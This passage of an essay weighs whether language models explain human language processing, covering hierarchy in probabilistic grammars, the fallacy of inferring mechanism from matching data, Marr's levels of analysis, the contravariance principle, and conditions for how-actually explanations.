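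Futrell and Mahowald use this commentary as their example of what they call the String Statistics Strawman. This is the inference from "trained on strings" to "represents only strings", which they trace to Chomsky's 1957 argument about "Colorless green ideas". They point out that a system can be both probabilistic and hierarchical. A grammar with four rules is enough to show this, if each rule has a probability of 1/4:

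- S → a S a
- S → b S b
- S → a a
- S → b b

The grammar produces "abba" by applying the first rule and then the last, so the string has a probability of 1/16. No sequence of rules produces "abab", so its probability is zero. Like a language model, the grammar gives every string a probability, but it does so by nesting one pair of letters inside another. Chomsky used the mirror-image strings it produces to show the limits of finite-state devices.

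This refutes the claim that a probabilistic model can't be hierarchical, but it doesn't show that a transformer learns hierarchy from text. Only experiments can show that, and the three studies differ in the strength of their evidence. A shared feature for plurals is more abstract than any word, but it doesn't require hierarchy. Boguraev and colleagues' result is more relevant because a gap depends on a filler elsewhere in the sentence. Still, a direction that means roughly "a gap is still to come" may not represent the whole structure. Futrell and Mahowald accept that models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and don't always generalise as people do.

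Besides the strawman, Bolhuis and colleagues argue that children pass through stages in which they use structures that the adults around them don't use, and that nothing similar happens when a language model is learning. This objection is about how models learn, so it would still count against them as an account of how children learn language even if a trained model represented every sentence exactly as Chomsky does.

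### Two clocks

Suppose that a model does represent structure, and that it also predicts people's reading times and brain activity. One might conclude that people process language in the same way. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that this kind of reasoning is common in research on the brain and is a logical fallacy. It goes like this:

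1. If a model does what people do, it will match data from people.
2. This model matches data from people.
3. Therefore, it does what people do.

This argument affirms the consequent, like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet. Researchers can make it valid by reversing the first step to claim that any model that matches the data does what people do. But Guest and Martin doubt that anybody would believe that claim if they saw it written down.

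They also notice that researchers don't apply the reversed rule consistently. Some image-recognition networks label a picture of a panda as a gibbon after someone changes it in ways that people can't see. Researchers more often conclude that the networks need adjusting, and few conclude that they are unlike people. If every match counts in favour of a model but a mismatch only leads to repairs, almost no result can count against it.

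Guest and Martin illustrate the fallacy by comparing clockwork and digital clocks, as Kodner and colleagues also do. Very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, an idea philosophers call multiple realizability.

A match isn't proof, but it can still be evidence, and it is stronger evidence when fewer other mechanisms would also match. Suppose a researcher gives a model a 10% chance of working as people do, and thinks a model that works that way would match the data 90% of the time. If 60% of models that work differently would also match, a match raises the chance only to 14%. If just 5% would, it raises the chance to 67%. The argument about the human mind therefore depends largely on whether there are many ways to be good at language or few.

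### What aeroplanes have in common with birds

Callegari and Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, compare models and speakers to aeroplanes and birds, which both fly but by fundamentally different means. They argue that language models don't have competence in the human sense, so the many grammar tests linguists designed to reveal human competence can't reveal it in models. They accept tests that measure performance, as long as nobody draws conclusions about competence from the results.

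The warning is fair, but the comparison doesn't support completely separating the study of models from the study of the mind. How much an aeroplane can teach us about birds depends on the question. It can't help explain how muscles move a wing, but the same physics of lift applies to both, and people can study it with a fixed wing in a wind tunnel.

Cognitive scientists often sort such questions with three levels of analysis that David Marr proposed in 1982:

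| Level | Question | Clocks | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve? | Showing the time | Understanding a sentence |
| Algorithmic | What steps and representations does it use? | Counting regular swings or vibrations | Keeping track of "keys" until the verb arrives |
| Implementation | What physical parts carry out the steps? | Cogs or a chip | Brain cells or computer hardware |

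Guest and Martin's clocks are more alike than they first appear, because both keep time with something that oscillates. Someone who opened the digital clock and found a vibrating crystal would be right to look for something that swings in the other clock. But they couldn't know in advance that they would find it, since a sundial also shows the time and has no swinging part.

Marr's scheme has critics. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neural networks blur the line between the algorithm and its implementation, since the same connections carry out the algorithm's steps and determine what those steps are. The distinction is still useful for specifying which level a result is about.

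Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, argue that surprisal can explain only part of how people process language. They compare today's enthusiasm for surprisal with that for a 1960s theory, which held that the more grammatical transformations it takes to derive a sentence, the harder the sentence is to process. That theory became a standard cautionary example in cognitive science, although some of its findings lasted. Surprisal gives much more accurate predictions but, like the older theory, it offers a single general measure of difficulty. It predicts which words will be hard, while psycholinguists also want to know what the mind does with each word as it arrives.

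The models' failures are informative for that purpose. Nair and Phillips cite work in which model probabilities fail to predict how people respond when a sentence swaps who did what to whom. They also mention linguistic illusions, sentences that seem fine until one thinks about them, such as "More people have been to Russia than I have".

Timing can help show which steps a program uses to reach an answer. In the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, each number is the sum of the two before it. One program finds the tenth number by working upwards from the start, which takes eight additions. Another breaks the tenth number into the ninth and the eighth, breaks each of those down in the same way, and so on, which takes 54 additions if it saves no results along the way. Both answer 55, so their answers can't distinguish them, but their running times might. Reading times give psycholinguists similar evidence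 about people, so a model that gives the right words but the wrong times probably uses different steps from a human reader.

### Aliens, sharks and dolphins

Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, concludes that language models are poor models of people at all three of Marr's levels. At the level of implementation, developers of neural networks long ago gave up close correspondence with biology in favour of whatever worked. At the computational level, Resnik doubts that one elegant principle can cover everything people do with language, because evolution adds new abilities to old parts instead of redesigning the whole. Even with a good theory at that level, researchers would still have to connect it to what the brain does in real time.

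The main disagreement is about the algorithmic level. Resnik imagines two aliens who come to Earth after billions of years of separate evolution. Within a year they read nearly everything ever written and become brilliant conversationalists, and they let scientists examine their brains freely. Resnik asks why anyone would expect those brains to use the same mechanisms as human brains. People who expect this of language models are using what Resnik calls the "argument from amazingness", that anything so good at such a human activity must work in a human way.

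Futrell and Mahowald have a better argument than amazement, based on the contravariance principle, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins have defended. The principle is that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so systems that succeed at a hard task are likely to resemble each other. For example, many simple devices can tell a circle from a square, but far fewer systems can recognise a face from any angle in any light. In the earlier example, a hard enough task would reduce the share of unlike systems that match people from 60% towards 5%.

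Resnik doubts that this works for language because language, unlike object recognition, involves very distinct problems as well as competing demands within a single problem. The possible solutions to separate problems multiply, so if a system had to solve five, each with three workable solutions, there would be 3⁵, or 243, ways to do the whole job. Futrell and Mahowald reply that psycholinguists have exaggerated the separation. Experiments since the 1990s suggest that people process sound, grammar and meaning together. If so, a solution to one problem would restrict the solutions to the others, and many of the 243 combinations would fail.

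Another commentary, *A promise of LLMs*, raises a different doubt about the principle. Large models learn from much more text than people do, so they may face a different and probably easier problem. If so, the principle gives little reason to expect large models to resemble people, but more reason to expect small models to do so if they learn from as much language as a child hears.

Resnik also gives a counterexample from biology. Sharks and dolphins face similar problems in catching prey, but sharks detect electric fields while dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald use the same example to argue the opposite. If dolphins were scientists studying how to catch prey, they would learn a lot from the arrival of sharks whose brains were easy to examine. They would have to reconsider what catching prey requires and ask whether the two mechanisms share anything at a more abstract level. Futrell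 and Mahowald conclude that it would be negligent not to study the aliens, and they endorse "cognitive xenobiology".

They are right that the sharks would be worth studying, but in saying so they concede much of Resnik's point. The scientists would learn that an animal can hunt without echoes, which is a how-possibly explanation, but they wouldn't learn how dolphins hear. Resnik observes that medical researchers choose their animals more carefully. They study tumours in mice and influenza in ferrets because they already know that mice share the relevant cancer genes with people and that ferrets' lungs are similar to ours. Nobody yet has comparable evidence for choosing Llama to study how people process English.

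Resnik wants linguists to keep using language models, but only as tools. For example, researchers have used models to generate many possible continuations of a sentence to measure what a reader might expect at each point. This method requires plausible text, which models undoubtedly produce, but assumes nothing about how they produce it.

### What it would take to explain people

Suzuki and Sugawara describe what a model would need to provide a how-actually explanation, one that identifies the mechanism people really use. They take two conditions from Cao and Yamins.

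The first condition is that the model must receive the same kind of input as people, perform the relevant task, and broadly predict how people behave, including their mistakes. The second, called transform similarity, concerns the model's internal states. Because no two people's brains are identical, neuroscientists use mathematical transformations to match activity in one brain to activity in another. A model meets the second condition if the same kind of transformation can match its internal states to activity in a brain. It doesn't need cells or blood vessels, as long as it keeps whatever is causally necessary for the ability.

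Their example of success is a network that recognises objects. It takes in natural images, as people and monkeys do, and makes errors similar to theirs. Its early layers best match the first visual area of the brain, its middle layers a later area, and its last layers an even later one. The network therefore goes through recognisable stages in the same order as the brain.

Suzuki and Sugawara conclude that current language models do not meet the first condition. The models do well on many grammar tests, but they underestimate how much trouble people have with misleading sentences. Standard models also learn from far more words than children hear. The BabyLM models learn from an amount closer to what children hear, but many of the best entrants went through their small training text hundreds or thousands of times, which no child does.

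The second condition is harder to judge. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that transformers predicted a substantial part of people's brain responses to sentences. Even untrained transformers did this to some extent. A later reanalysis of some of the same data attributed much of the success to simple properties such as sentence length and word position. Neuroscientists also know less about language than about vision. A survey found that they don't agree on the boundaries of Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the two best-known language regions. They have no accepted sequence of stages for language in the brain, so nobody can say whether a model's layers follow the same sequence.

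On present evidence, the models fail the first condition. Whether they meet the second is uncertain, partly because of what we don't know about the brain. Suzuki and Sugawara expect this to become clearer as both fields progress, and they place models on a continuum between possible and actual explanations. Neither condition concerns why someone built the model, so a commercial network that met both would explain more about people than a university's network that met neither.

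Linguists can test ideas from a model on people long before the model meets these conditions. Boguraev and colleagues' finding about people and things is a good candidate. Researchers could have volunteers read a sentence such as "It was the boy that the man liked", then measure how quickly they read a question about a person or about an object. If people resemble Pythia, the first sentence should speed up their reading more when the question is about a person. The researchers would need to separate the effect of meaning from the effect of repeating particular words, which the experiment on Pythia didn't fully do. If a large enough experiment found no such difference, that would be good evidence that English speakers don't share Pythia's sensitivity.
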